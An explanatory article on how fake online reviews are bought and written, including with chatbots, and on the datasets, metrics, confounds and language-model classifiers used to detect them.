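# Using large language models to detect fake online reviews, and the limits of that approach

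## What fake reviews are and what a detector is asked to decide

An online review is a short account of a product, business or service that a customer posts for other customers to read, usually with a star rating. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) cites surveys which found that reviews strongly influence the decisions of around 70% of consumers. Ratings also influence where a product appears in a shop's search results, so more people see sellers with more and better reviews, and this gives some sellers a reason to cheat.

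A fake review is a review that does not reflect a real experience of the product or service, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Shops and review sites try to find and remove these reviews. People now use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, both to write fake reviews cheaply and to help find them.

### How people make and sell fake reviews

Fake reviews are older than language models, and much of the trade does not need them. In the simplest kind, an owner praises their own business or criticises a rival. In 2010 the British historian Orlando Figes posted Amazon reviews that complimented his own books and criticised those of competitors. Earlier research on the review site Yelp, summarised in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), used reviews flagged by the site's own filter as a proxy for fake ones. It found more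 of them on the pages of restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or had many close competitors.

People who don't want to write their own fake reviews can buy them. Foran (2026), in *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews*, describes "fake review rings" that sell positive reviews to help a business or negative ones to hurt its competition. Prices are low. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) identified six Singapore businesses, including a law firm and a funeral home, that had commissioned fake reviews from two suppliers. Mothership's *Multiple Gain City outlets hit with fake 1-star reviews* (2026) describes something close to extortion, in which strangers offered staff of an electronics chain a service for removing negative reviews, and a run of one-star ratings followed. The ratings had no comments, so a detector that relies on text could not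 assess them.

The best-documented market is for Amazon reviews. In 2020 He and colleagues counted about 23 active Facebook groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each and 568 requests for fake reviews per group per day. Oak and Shafiq (2021), in *The Fault in the Stars*, infiltrated one fake-review service and surveyed 38 of its brokers, or agents, and 36 of its reviewers, whom the agents call "jennies". Typically, a seller hires agents, who advertise the product on social media. The reviewer buys it on Amazon at full price and sends the agent a screenshot of the order. After delivery, the reviewer posts a five-star review and sends a second screenshot once it is live. The seller then refunds the price outside Amazon, usually through PayPal, and pays the agent four or five dollars.

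The resulting review is by a real customer with a real account, an ordinary shopping history and a purchase that Amazon has verified. According to He and colleagues, the reviewer often has not used or even opened the product. One reviewer in Oak and Shafiq's survey resold the goods on Facebook for about three quarters of the price.

Cruder methods are also still in use. Some brokers run the accounts themselves, by hand or with bots, or pay online pieceworkers to post in bulk. In a practice called brushing, a seller places fake orders for its own goods, ships an empty box or a trinket so that the order counts as valid, and then posts a review as the buyer. Osborne's report, which the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project published in October 2026, describes the trade as a set of black markets operating in plain sight. Sellers solicit five-star reviews through platforms such as Facebook, and specialised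 websites coordinate people or bots to post them. Osborne adds that the trade encourages its own growth, because honest sellers who lose business to cheats and have no recourse are tempted to start buying reviews too.

Language models have made fake reviews nearly free to write. In *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore reported that a car-detailing business had used ChatGPT to write five-star reviews and had posted them under its customers' names without asking them. A year later, the commission described a larger operation, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). One provider allegedly supplied about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews and a dashboard for managing ratings, but still relied on people recruited on Telegram to post the reviews.

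It is hard to say how many fake reviews are machine-written. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports a late 2024 estimate by the Transparency Company, which makes detection software. Of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services, the firm judged nearly 14%, or about 10 million, likely to be fake. It was highly confident that AI had written 2.3 million of the 73 million in whole or in part. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes. Both figures rest on the firm's own software, the second is probably an undercount, and both may be out of date after two years in a fast-changing field. Still, the gap between them is a reason not to treat "fake" and "AI-generated" as the same thing.

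### Two separate questions about one review

A language model may or may not have written a review, and the reviewer may or may not have had the experience the review describes. Here is an invented review of the same kettle for each of the four combinations.

| | Real experience | No real experience |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | "Boils fast, lid sticks. Had it since March and its still going. Cord too short for my counter so 4 stars." | "LOVE this kettle!! Use it every morning for my tea and my husband is obsessed too. So quiet. Just buy it." |
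| **A language model wrote it** | "The kettle boils quickly and has worked reliably since March. However, the lid tends to stick, and the cord is rather short." | "This kettle has been a game-changer for my mornings. It pairs a sleek design with rapid boiling and suits any kitchen." |

Honest customers submitted the two reviews on the left. One typed the review on a phone. The other, whose English is shaky, gave a chatbot notes and asked for clean sentences. On the right, the enthusiastic tea drinker is a paid buyer who hasn't taken the kettle out of its box, and a chatbot wrote the last review at the seller's request.

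Even a test that detects machine writing perfectly would not reliably separate fake reviews from genuine ones. It would catch a seller's chatbot-written review, but it would also flag an honest customer with shaky English who used a chatbot, and it would miss a paid buyer who wrote the review without one. Better detection of machine writing would not fix these errors, because the test is already right about how each review was written.

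Some honest customers use AI to write reviews. ABC News reports that some non-native speakers use it to get the language right. When the article appeared, Amazon and Trustpilot said they accepted AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience, while Yelp's guidelines required reviewers to write their own copy. Under a rule like Yelp's, machine-written text is itself a violation, so a test for it directly checks whether a review breaks the rule, but it can't show whether the customer ate at the restaurant.

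Both distinctions in the grid are unclear in some cases. A customer may ask a chatbot to fix three commas or to turn "good kettle" into two paragraphs, and no obvious point separates a corrected human text from a machine-written one. Experience with the product is also hard to classify. One reviewer surveyed by Oak and Shafiq had furnished a new home through the scheme and presumably used the products. He et al. call a review incentivised when the reviewer gets a free or discounted product whatever the verdict, usually with a disclosure, and fake when the refund depends on a five-star rating and nobody discloses it. That fits the definition used here, because a rating agreed before the product arrives does not report the buyer's opinion, even if the buyer happens to like the product.

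In the Singapore car-detailing case, the fake reviews carried the names of real customers, with the real registration numbers and photographs of their cars. ChatGPT had tailored each text to the service the customer had received, so checking the details against the company's books would have revealed nothing wrong. The reviews were fake because the opinions in them were the company's, not the customers'. The case began when a customer complained about a review she had found under her name. The commission then contacted other customers, and its analysis of the page showed that five-star reviews had arrived in bulk on certain dates. Its account of the case does not rely on how the reviews were worded.

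### What a language model is and how a detector can use one

A language model is a program that estimates which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Given "The kettle boils very", a model might assign a probability of 50% to "quickly", 30% to "fast" and tiny probabilities to thousands of other tokens. A neural network computes these estimates through a long series of arithmetic operations using adjustable numbers called weights, of which large models have billions. Developers set the weights by running the network on a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

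The program writes by picking a token according to its estimates of what comes next, adding it to the text and repeating. Further training on instructions and good responses turns the program into a chatbot that does what a user asks. The procedure doesn't depend on experience with a product, so a model can write a plausible review of a kettle that nobody has used.

A detector can use a language model in three ways. The first is as a trained classifier. A developer fine-tunes an existing model, which means continuing its training on reviews already labeled "fake" or "genuine". The developer usually replaces the part of the network that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a single score between 0 and 1, and training raises that score for fake reviews and lowers it for genuine ones. The classifier learns whatever differs between the two groups, which may be dishonesty or an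 accident of how the reviews were collected.

A general-purpose chatbot can also classify reviews without any extra training. The site sends the model a prompt containing the review and an instruction such as "Decide whether this hotel review is fake. Answer yes or no and give a reason." This is called zero-shot prompting, or few-shot prompting if the prompt also includes a handful of labelled examples. It takes minutes to set up and produces an explanation with each answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached that answer.

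The third use makes no verdict at all. On the way to a prediction, the network converts text into lists of numbers, and a developer can take one such list, often several hundred to a few thousand numbers long, to stand for a whole review. This is an embedding. Training arranges embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

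similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent two texts, is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. "The lid sticks" and "hard to get the top open" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be fairly close together. A site can feed embeddings to a simpler classifier, attach them to accounts in a network of reviewers, or search them for clusters, such as twenty reviews that all paraphrase one script. A cluster doesn't prove that reviews are fake, because twenty honest owners of a kettle with a bad lid will also write similar things.

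### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody chooses a threshold above which the site treats a review as suspect. Take 1,000 invented reviews, of which 100 are fake, and a detector with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of numbers in this table.

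- The base rate is the share of all reviews that are fake: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of fake reviews that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- The false positive rate is the share of genuine reviews that the detector wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 93.5% here, only 3.5 points above the 90% that a detector would score by never flagging anything.

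People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, and the two can be far apart. A reviewer who hears that the detector wrongly flags only 5% of genuine reviews may be surprised to learn that 36% of the flagged reviews are genuine. The reason is that honest reviews outnumber fakes nine to one, so a small share of them is still a lot of reviews. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b:

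precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A detector with 94% precision on a test set that is half fake would have only 25% precision on a site where 2% of reviews are fake, even if its error rates stay the same. Three of every four reviews it flags there would come from honest customers. Researchers often test on sets that are half fake, so the precision reported in a paper seldom holds on a live site.

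Oak and Shafiq's own experiment shows the effect. They trained classifiers to separate 1,600 products whose sellers were soliciting paid reviews from 1,600 comparison products. The best reached a precision of 81% and a recall of 83%. The other 19% of the products it flagged, which Oak and Shafiq call false positives, were comparison products. The false positive rate, which is the share of comparison products wrongly flagged, works out at about the same, 19 or 20%, but only because the two groups were the same size. In a catalogue where one product in ten bought reviews, the same classifier would have a precision of about 32%. Oak and Shafiq suggest that a system in production needs more than 99%. To reach that while still catching 80 fakes, the invented detector above could not wrongly flag any of the 900 genuine reviews.

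All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake review above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 reviews contain 90,000 possible pairs of one fake and one genuine review, and an AUC of 0.9 means that the fake gets the higher score in 81,000 of them, counting a tie as half. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over every threshold, including many that no site would use. Two detectors with the same AUC can differ a lot at the strict thresholds a site needs if it wants few false alarms.

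A test for machine writing can be a poor detector of fake reviews even if it makes no mistakes about authorship. Suppose that language models wrote 40 of the 100 fakes and that 90 of the 900 honest customers had a chatbot tidy their prose. A flawless test for machine writing flags all 130 of these reviews. As a detector of fake reviews, it has a recall of 40%, a precision of 31% and an AUC of 0.65. If the number of honest customers using a chatbot rises from 90 to 270, precision falls to 13%, even though the test still identifies machine writing perfectly.

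## Where the labels come from

Developers need labelled reviews to train a classifier and a separate set of labelled reviews to test it. These labels are hard to get because usually only the reviewer and whoever paid for the review know for certain that it is fake, and both have good reason to keep quiet.

Readers are poor judges of deception, so researchers can't rely on paying people to label reviews as real or fake, as they do for many other tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative ones. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) gave three undergraduates 160 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The students judged 62%, 57% and 53% of the reviews correctly, and only the best did significantly better than chance. All three tended to believe the reviews were real. One called fewer than 12% of them fake and missed four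 fakes in five.

The students also disagreed with each other. A common measure of agreement between judges is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The three students scored 0.11. Pooling their votes did not help either, since the majority verdict was right only 58% of the time.

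In early work, Jindal and Liu (2008) avoided human judges by labelling duplicate and near-duplicate Amazon reviews as fake and the rest as genuine. Ott and colleagues object that copied reviews are unlikely to be typical of fakes, and that ordinary plagiarism software can find them. Good labels are also scarce outside research on reviews. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) found that only 36 of 289 reports on detecting lies in text used verifiable ground truth.

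Researchers have mostly obtained fake reviews by hiring people to write them, collecting those that a site's own filter flagged, generating them with a language model, or investigating the market where sellers buy them.

### Fakes written to order

A researcher who commissions a fake review knows that it is fake. Ott and colleagues posted 400 jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid to do short online tasks. Each job gave the name and website of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. The worker had to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department, for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive review that seemed to come from a customer. Each worker could write only one review and was paid one dollar. About 12% of the submissions arrived within a minute of the worker accepting the job, including a 114-word review that took five seconds. Ott and colleagues suspect that these workers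 had started writing before they accepted, to get round the time limit.

For the genuine half, they collected all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They dropped reviews that were below five stars, not in English, very short or by first-time reviewers, whom they considered more likely to write fakes. From the remaining 2,124, they picked 400 with about the same spread of lengths as the fakes. *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, by Ott, Cardie and Hancock, later added negative reviews. The catalogue entry *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022) lists 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews, with the genuine negative ones coming from six sites, including Expedia, Priceline and Yelp.

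The fake labels in this corpus are about as certain as such labels can be, but the genuine labels are assumed. Nobody checked that the people posting on TripAdvisor had stayed at the hotels or had written without pay.

A simple classifier that counted words, word pairs and psychological categories of words reached 89.8% accuracy on the original 800 reviews, tested only on hotels that were not in its training data. It may have relied on signs other than deceit, because the two groups of reviews were written in different circumstances. Crowd workers wrote the fakes for a dollar each, most of them presumably without ever having visited the hotel. Travellers wrote the genuine reviews by choice, on a site with its own conventions. Any wording associated with one of these circumstances helps the classifier as much as a real sign of deceit would.

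Ott and colleagues found that the genuine reviews had more spatial and concrete words, such as "bathroom", "floor", "location" and "small", while the fakes used "husband", "vacation" and "luxury" more often. They linked this to psychological research suggesting that liars have trouble inventing spatial detail. In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2014), Li, Ott and colleagues tested the idea on liars who knew the place. They asked 14 employees of seven hotels each to write ten very positive reviews of their own hotel and ten very negative reviews of its biggest local rival.

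The employees' praise for their own hotels had plenty of spatial detail, and more nouns and adjectives than real customers' reviews, but their attacks on rivals lacked spatial detail. The cue therefore seems to depend on whether the writer knows the building, and a hotel that wants a convincing fake can ask its own staff. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the employees' fakes from the crowd workers' fakes. It was right 76% of the time, not far below its 82% at telling crowd workers' fakes from customers' reviews. The employees and the crowd workers were all lying, so the 76% must come from some other difference between them.

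Li and colleagues found two cues that looked more general, exaggerated feeling and frequent use of "I" and "my". They also caution that anyone who writes a fake review at a researcher's request has permission to lie, and may write differently from a real cheat.

### A review site's own filter

Researchers who want fake reviews from a real site often use Yelp, which has filtered suspicious reviews since 2005 but still lets the public read them. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, collected 64,195 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. They treated the 9,170 that Yelp had filtered, about 14%, as fake and the rest as genuine. Rayana and Akoglu later built two larger sets, YelpNYC and YelpZIP, in the same way. Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026), in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*,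 merged the two into a collection of 768,683 reviews, again with 14% labeled fake.

These are real posts in their natural proportions, and they come with dates, ratings and reviewer histories, which commissioned fakes lack. But the labels are only another detector's output. Yelp keeps its algorithm secret, and Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues note in *Fake Opinion Detection* that neither Yelp nor Amazon has said much about how it assembled the datasets it released. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Yelp accepts that its filter catches some honest reviews and considers the trade-off worthwhile.

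A model trained on these labels learns to imitate the filter, and a test on the same labels gives higher scores to closer imitations. Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are fake, and its filter removes 140, of which 70 are fake. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 fakes, including the 70 that the filter removed. Scored against the filter's labels, it would have a precision of 70% and a recall of 50%. An exact copy of the filter would score 100% on both and rank above the perfect detector, although its true precision is 50% and its true recall 70%.

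Wording is a much weaker guide to Yelp's verdicts than to commissioned fakes. Mukherjee and colleagues rebuilt the method of Ott and colleagues and got 88.8% accuracy on the original Chicago reviews, but at best 67.6% on a comparable set of four- and five-star Yelp hotel reviews. They suggested that Yelp's labels might be very noisy, or that fake reviewers on Yelp might write differently from crowd workers.

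To decide between these, they compared how often each word occurs in fake and in genuine reviews. Let F(w) be the share of all words in the fake reviews that are the word w, N(w) its share in the genuine reviews, and M(w) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence adds up the differences over all words:

JS = ½ Σ F(w) log₂(F(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ N(w) log₂(N(w)/M(w))

It is 0 if the two groups use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. It was 0.274 for the commissioned fakes and their genuine counterparts, and 0.125 for the Yelp hotel reviews. Most words were about equally common in filtered and unfiltered Yelp reviews, but a fairly small number, such as "us", "price", "nice" and "deal", were much more common in the filtered ones.

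Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that fake reviewers on Yelp try to write like ordinary customers but overuse a few words. However, a filter that pays little attention to wording and catches many honest reviewers by mistake would also produce a low divergence. They respond that the filtered reviewers also behaved strangely, for example by posting many reviews in one day, and take this as evidence that most of the labels are right. This argument is partly circular. They suspect that Yelp's filter uses behaviour, and if it does, the accounts it filters will look strange on behavioural measures whether or not their reviews are fake.

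### Text from a generator

Some researchers generate the fake reviews themselves. They take reviews from a shop and label them genuine, then have a language model write the same number of new ones and label those fake. Kostin and colleagues describe a set of 40,000 reviews that Salminen and colleagues built this way. Half are from Amazon, and half are from two early language models, ULMFiT and GPT-2.

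The labels in such a set reliably identify who wrote each review, at least for the machine-written ones, but they are a poor indicator of whether the review is honest. A paid buyer's review, like the one of the unopened kettle, would count as genuine because it came from the shop. An honest review written with a chatbot's help would either be missing from the set or, if it was taken from the shop, count as human. A classifier trained on these labels cannot learn the difference between machine-written and fake reviews.

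A classifier trained on machine-written reviews may not learn to recognise machine writing in general. Each model tends to repeat certain phrases and write reviews of a typical length, and a researcher who uses one prompt for every product will get thousands of similar reviews. The classifier can score well by learning these patterns, which may disappear with the next model or a different prompt.

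### Fakes traced to the people who buy them

Investigators can join the Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, as He and colleagues did, and list products whose sellers are buying reviews. This evidence doesn't depend on a detector or on people asked to invent reviews, but it labels products rather than individual reviews. Each of the 1,600 soliciting products in Oak and Shafiq's experiment may have had honest reviews as well as bought ones, and a recruiting post doesn't identify which are which. A model trained on such a list might also learn what sort of product sellers promote in this way. The list also omits sellers who recruit in places the investigators haven't looked.

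Journalists have sometimes identified individual fakes. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2021) describes DeRev, a dataset containing Amazon book reviews that investigative reporters had exposed as fake. For the genuine class, its makers used reviews of books by famous authors such as Arthur Conan Doyle and Stephen King, assuming that nobody would bother to fake those. A classifier could do well on this dataset by using mentions of Sherlock Holmes to identify genuine reviews. Fornaciari and colleagues later had crowd workers write fake reviews and found that these differed from the ones reporters had exposed, which is another reason to doubt that commissioned fakes can stand in for real ones.

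### Separating deceit from everything else

In all of these datasets, something other than honesty varies with the label. Soldner and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how much this matters. They looked at two confounds, factors that vary with the one under study and can be mistaken for it: whether the writer owned the product and where the researchers got the review.

Soldner and colleagues recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Phone owners named the phones they had liked most and least, and wrote about both. The researchers randomly assigned owners to give either their real opinion or its opposite, so some people praised a phone they disliked. Other participants reviewed phones from brands they had never owned. They could look the phones up online but could not paste text into the form. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews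 with the "verified purchase" mark and matched them to the participants' reviews by rating and, where possible, by phone model. This gave them 4,168 reviews, which they could use to compare groups that differed in one respect or in several.

Their classifier used word counts, parts of speech and psychological word categories. The data had equal numbers of reviews from both groups, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

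| Groups compared | What differs | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners lying / owners honest | Deceit | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Non-owners lying / owners lying | Ownership | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Honest participants / Amazon customers | Origin | 88.3% | 85.2% |
| Non-owners lying / owners honest | Deceit and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Owners lying / Amazon customers | Deceit and origin | 86.9% | 84.4% |
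| Non-owners lying / Amazon customers | All three | 88.1% | 87.3% |

The classifier distinguished honest participants' reviews from Amazon customers' with 85 to 88% accuracy, although neither group was supposed to be lying. It did no better, or only slightly better, at distinguishing non-owners' fakes from Amazon reviews, the kind of comparison that Ott and colleagues' corpus allows. When deceit was the only difference, accuracy was 60% for positive reviews and 70% for negative ones. A study that mixed all three factors would therefore have overstated its accuracy at detecting deceit by 28 percentage points for positive reviews and 17 for negative ones.

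Participants also wrote "smartphone" more often than Amazon customers did, and in positive reviews they wrote "camera" more often too. Amazon customers used more words about people, perhaps because they were also reviewing the delivery and customer service. When Soldner and colleagues compared owners' deceptive positive reviews with Amazon reviews, "smartphone" and "camera" ranked as the two strongest signs of deceit.

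Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, since paid buyers have verified purchases too. This makes the comparisons involving Amazon less reliable, but doesn't affect the one between honest and lying owners, where accuracy was low. A more serious limitation is that the classifier was simple and was trained on only a few hundred reviews per group, so a better model with more data might detect more differences in the text. Still, an earlier study by Salvetti and colleagues, which Soldner and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Its classifier could tell honest reviews from reviews of unfamiliar products, though not very well, and did no better than chance when people lied about products they knew.

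The 60% figure is probably the most relevant in the table to the trade in Amazon reviews. Paid buyers receive the product, so their closest match in the experiment is an owner who praises a phone they dislike.

### Why "Chicago" predicts deceit

In the corpus of Ott and colleagues, "chicago" tops the list of words that point to a fake. This looks odd, given that all of the hotels are in Chicago. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, set out to explain it. They trained a logistic regression classifier on all 1,600 reviews. Such a classifier learns a weight for each word and computes

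P(fake) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where each x measures how prominent a word is in the review, each w is that word's weight and b is a constant. A word with a positive weight raises the probability that the review is fake, and a word with a negative weight lowers it. Thirty words were strong predictors in all ten rounds of training. "Chicago", "luxury", "husband" and "vacation" were among those that pointed to a fake, while "bathroom", "street" and "priceline" pointed to a genuine review.

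Qu and colleagues then asked four LLMs what might explain these words. The explanation for "Chicago" is that people who invent a stay tend to mention places and brands, and often give the hotel's full name, including the city. A real guest writing on a Chicago hotel's page has little need to mention the city. The task may have encouraged this, because each crowd worker started with the hotel's name and website.

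LLMs can give plausible but wrong explanations. Some of the genuine reviews in the corpus came from Priceline, so the word "priceline" may partly reveal where the researchers collected them. The models instead attributed the word to genuine guests' interest in prices and booking sites.

The word "Chicago" no longer helps a classifier detect fake reviews when the hotels are in other cities. An invented review of a Houston hotel may well mention Houston, but a classifier trained on Chicago hotels has had little chance to learn a weight for that word. Qu and colleagues tested their classifier on 240 genuine and 240 fake reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), fell to 0.70 from an average of 0.88 on Chicago hotels.

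They also tried replacing the words with nine broader patterns, such as the use of prominent place and brand names. To score a review on a pattern, they prompted an open language model, Gemma-7B, to write a hotel review that fitted the pattern. They then calculated the probability that the model would produce the actual review, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. One classifier used only these nine scores, and another combined them with the words.

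| Trained on Chicago, tested on the other cities | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 74.0% | 83.6% | 59.6% | 0.70 |
| Patterns only | 71.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 0.75 |
| Words and patterns | 77.9% | 86.0% | 66.7% | 0.75 |

The word classifier missed 97 of the 240 fakes, as one would expect when some of the words that used to identify fakes are no longer there, and wrongly flagged only 28 genuine reviews. The patterns alone caught many more fakes but wrongly flagged 102 genuine reviews, so the higher F1 is hardly an improvement for a site that wants to leave honest customers alone. Adding the patterns to the word classifier helped it catch 17 more fakes and wrongly flag two fewer genuine reviews.

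Fake reviews of hotels in other cities also seem to name the city often. When Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on the other three cities, the names of those cities were among the strongest signs of a fake. Li and colleagues had earlier found a smaller loss of accuracy between cities. Their classifier, trained on Chicago hotels, was 80% accurate in New York but only 55% accurate on reviews of doctors.

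But crowd workers wrote all of these fakes. Mukherjee and colleagues tested fakes from a different source. They trained a classifier on the 800 reviews that Ott and colleagues had first collected, then tested it on Yelp reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. The classifier agreed with Yelp's filter 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### The main datasets

| Dataset | Size | Language | Source of fakes | Source of genuine reviews | Known flaw |
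|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago hotels, from Ott and colleagues | 1,600 reviews, half fake | English | Crowd workers | TripAdvisor and five other sites | Writer, website and knowledge of the hotel all change with the label |
| Hotels in three other cities, used by Qu and colleagues | 480 reviews, half fake | English | Crowd workers | Travellers | Small, with the same confounds as the Chicago set |
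| Hotels, restaurants and doctors, from Li and colleagues | 3,032 reviews, 1,632 of them fake; includes the Chicago set | English | Crowd workers, employees and doctors | Customers' online reviews | Few fakes by insiders, and only 32 by doctors |
| Yelp Chicago, from Mukherjee and colleagues | 64,195 reviews, 14% filtered | English | Reviews that Yelp's filter rejected | Reviews that the filter let through | Labels repeat the filter's mistakes |
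| YelpNYC and YelpZIP, merged by Kostin and colleagues | 768,683 reviews, 14% filtered | English | Reviews that Yelp's filter rejected | Reviews that the filter let through | Labels repeat the filter's mistakes |
| Salminen and colleagues' generated reviews | 40,000 reviews, half machine-written | English | ULMFiT and GPT-2 | Amazon | Labels record authorship; both generators are old |
| Smartphones, from Soldner and colleagues | 4,168 reviews, a third fake | English | Prolific participants, with and without the phone | Prolific participants and verified Amazon buyers | One type of product; participants lied on request |

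## Classifiers trained on labelled reviews

The classifiers in the studies above mostly counted words and short phrases. Newer ones usually start from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or RoBERTa, a version Facebook trained on more text a year later. Both learned to fill in words hidden at random in a text, using the words on both sides of each gap rather than only those before it. They can't hold a conversation, but they are small and cheap to run, which matters to a site with millions of reviews to score.

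### From a review to a score

The smaller version of RoBERTa has about 125 million weights. It processes a review such as "The lid sticks" as follows.

1. A program splits the review into tokens, puts a special marker in front and replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary of about 50,000.
2. The model looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. So far, "sticks" has the same entry whether the review is about a lid or firewood.
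3. Twelve layers revise these lists in turn. In each layer, every token's list takes in a weighted mixture of the other tokens' lists, and the model computes the weights from how well the lists match. The list for "sticks" can now reflect the word "lid".
4. The developer takes the final list for the marker, which by now draws on the whole review, as the review's embedding. A new final layer turns it into a score.

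If h is the embedding, w the weights of the final layer and b a constant, then

z = w · h + b

p(fake) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. Qu and colleagues' word classifier used the same formula, but anyone could look up the weight it gave to a word such as "Chicago". The 768 numbers in an embedding don't correspond to particular words, so it is much harder to find out what a fine-tuned classifier relies on.

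### Learning from the labels

The new final layer starts with random weights, so its first scores mean nothing. Training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which for one review is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the score and y is 1 if the label is "fake" and 0 if it is "genuine". A fake review with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The training program works out how the loss on a small batch of reviews would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This changes the weights inside RoBERTa as well as those in the final layer.

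A few passes through the training data are usually enough. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (*Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, 2026) made five passes, tested the classifier on held-out reviews after each one, and kept the version that performed best.

If fakes are rare, a classifier can get a fairly low loss by giving almost every review a low score. Developers often respond by multiplying the loss on fakes by a class weight c:

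loss = −[c y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

In the Yelp collections, where 14% of reviews carry the label "fake", a weight of about 6 makes the two classes count equally. It also inflates the scores. If a certain kind of review is fake with probability q, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

p = cq / (cq + 1 − q)

With c = 6 and q = 0.14, this gives a completely ordinary review a score of 49%, so a site that treated the score as a probability would suspect far too many customers. Weighting also doesn't add information, because a developer with 50 fakes still has only 50 examples of fakes to learn from.

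### Fine-tuning a large model cheaply

Some developers fine-tune models with billions of weights instead. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory because the training program has to store several extra numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this extra storage.

Much of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a large table of weights W₀. Low-rank adaptation leaves W₀ as it is and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, A and B:

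h = W₀x + BAx

If x has 4,096 numbers, W₀ has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A developer might choose a rank of 8, which makes A an 8 × 4,096 matrix and B a 4,096 × 8 matrix. Together they have 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W₀. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and training then changes only A and B. Afterwards the developer can add BA to W₀, which leaves a model of the original size and speed.

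The correction can take only a limited range of forms, though this is often enough for sorting texts into two groups. A site could also keep one large model and a small pair of tables for each type of product, but it would still need labelled reviews for each type.

### High scores on familiar reviews

In the best-known early result, published in 2022, Salminen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on their set of 40,000 reviews, half of them written by GPT-2. The classifier was right about 97% of the time on reviews it had not seen, while people were right about 55% of the time. People have not become noticeably better at this since. In *Genuine or Fake?*, Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025) asked 151 consumers for 906 verdicts on genuine and AI-generated reviews, and 53.2% of the verdicts were correct. The consumers did especially badly on negative AI-generated reviews.

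The comparison with people is a little unfair, since the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled reviews from the same generator. *Improving trust in online reviews* (Santos and Antonio, 2025) reports that Salminen and colleagues also found telltale differences in GPT-2's reviews, which were shorter and less detailed, with too many superlatives and fewer verbs. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the 97% figure is mainly of historical interest.

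In 2023, Gambetti and Han did similar work on restaurants. They took reviews by Yelp's "elite" members, who are more likely than most to be genuine customers, had a GPT model write fake ones, and fine-tuned a detector that outperformed existing ones. Santos and Antonio report that Gambetti and Han also found that the machine-written reviews were easier to read and that people sometimes rated them as more useful than human ones. Gambetti and Han also reported that accounts posting machine-written reviews on Yelp had fewer earlier reviews, friends and photos. That finding depends on the detector having correctly classified reviews whose origin nobody had checked.

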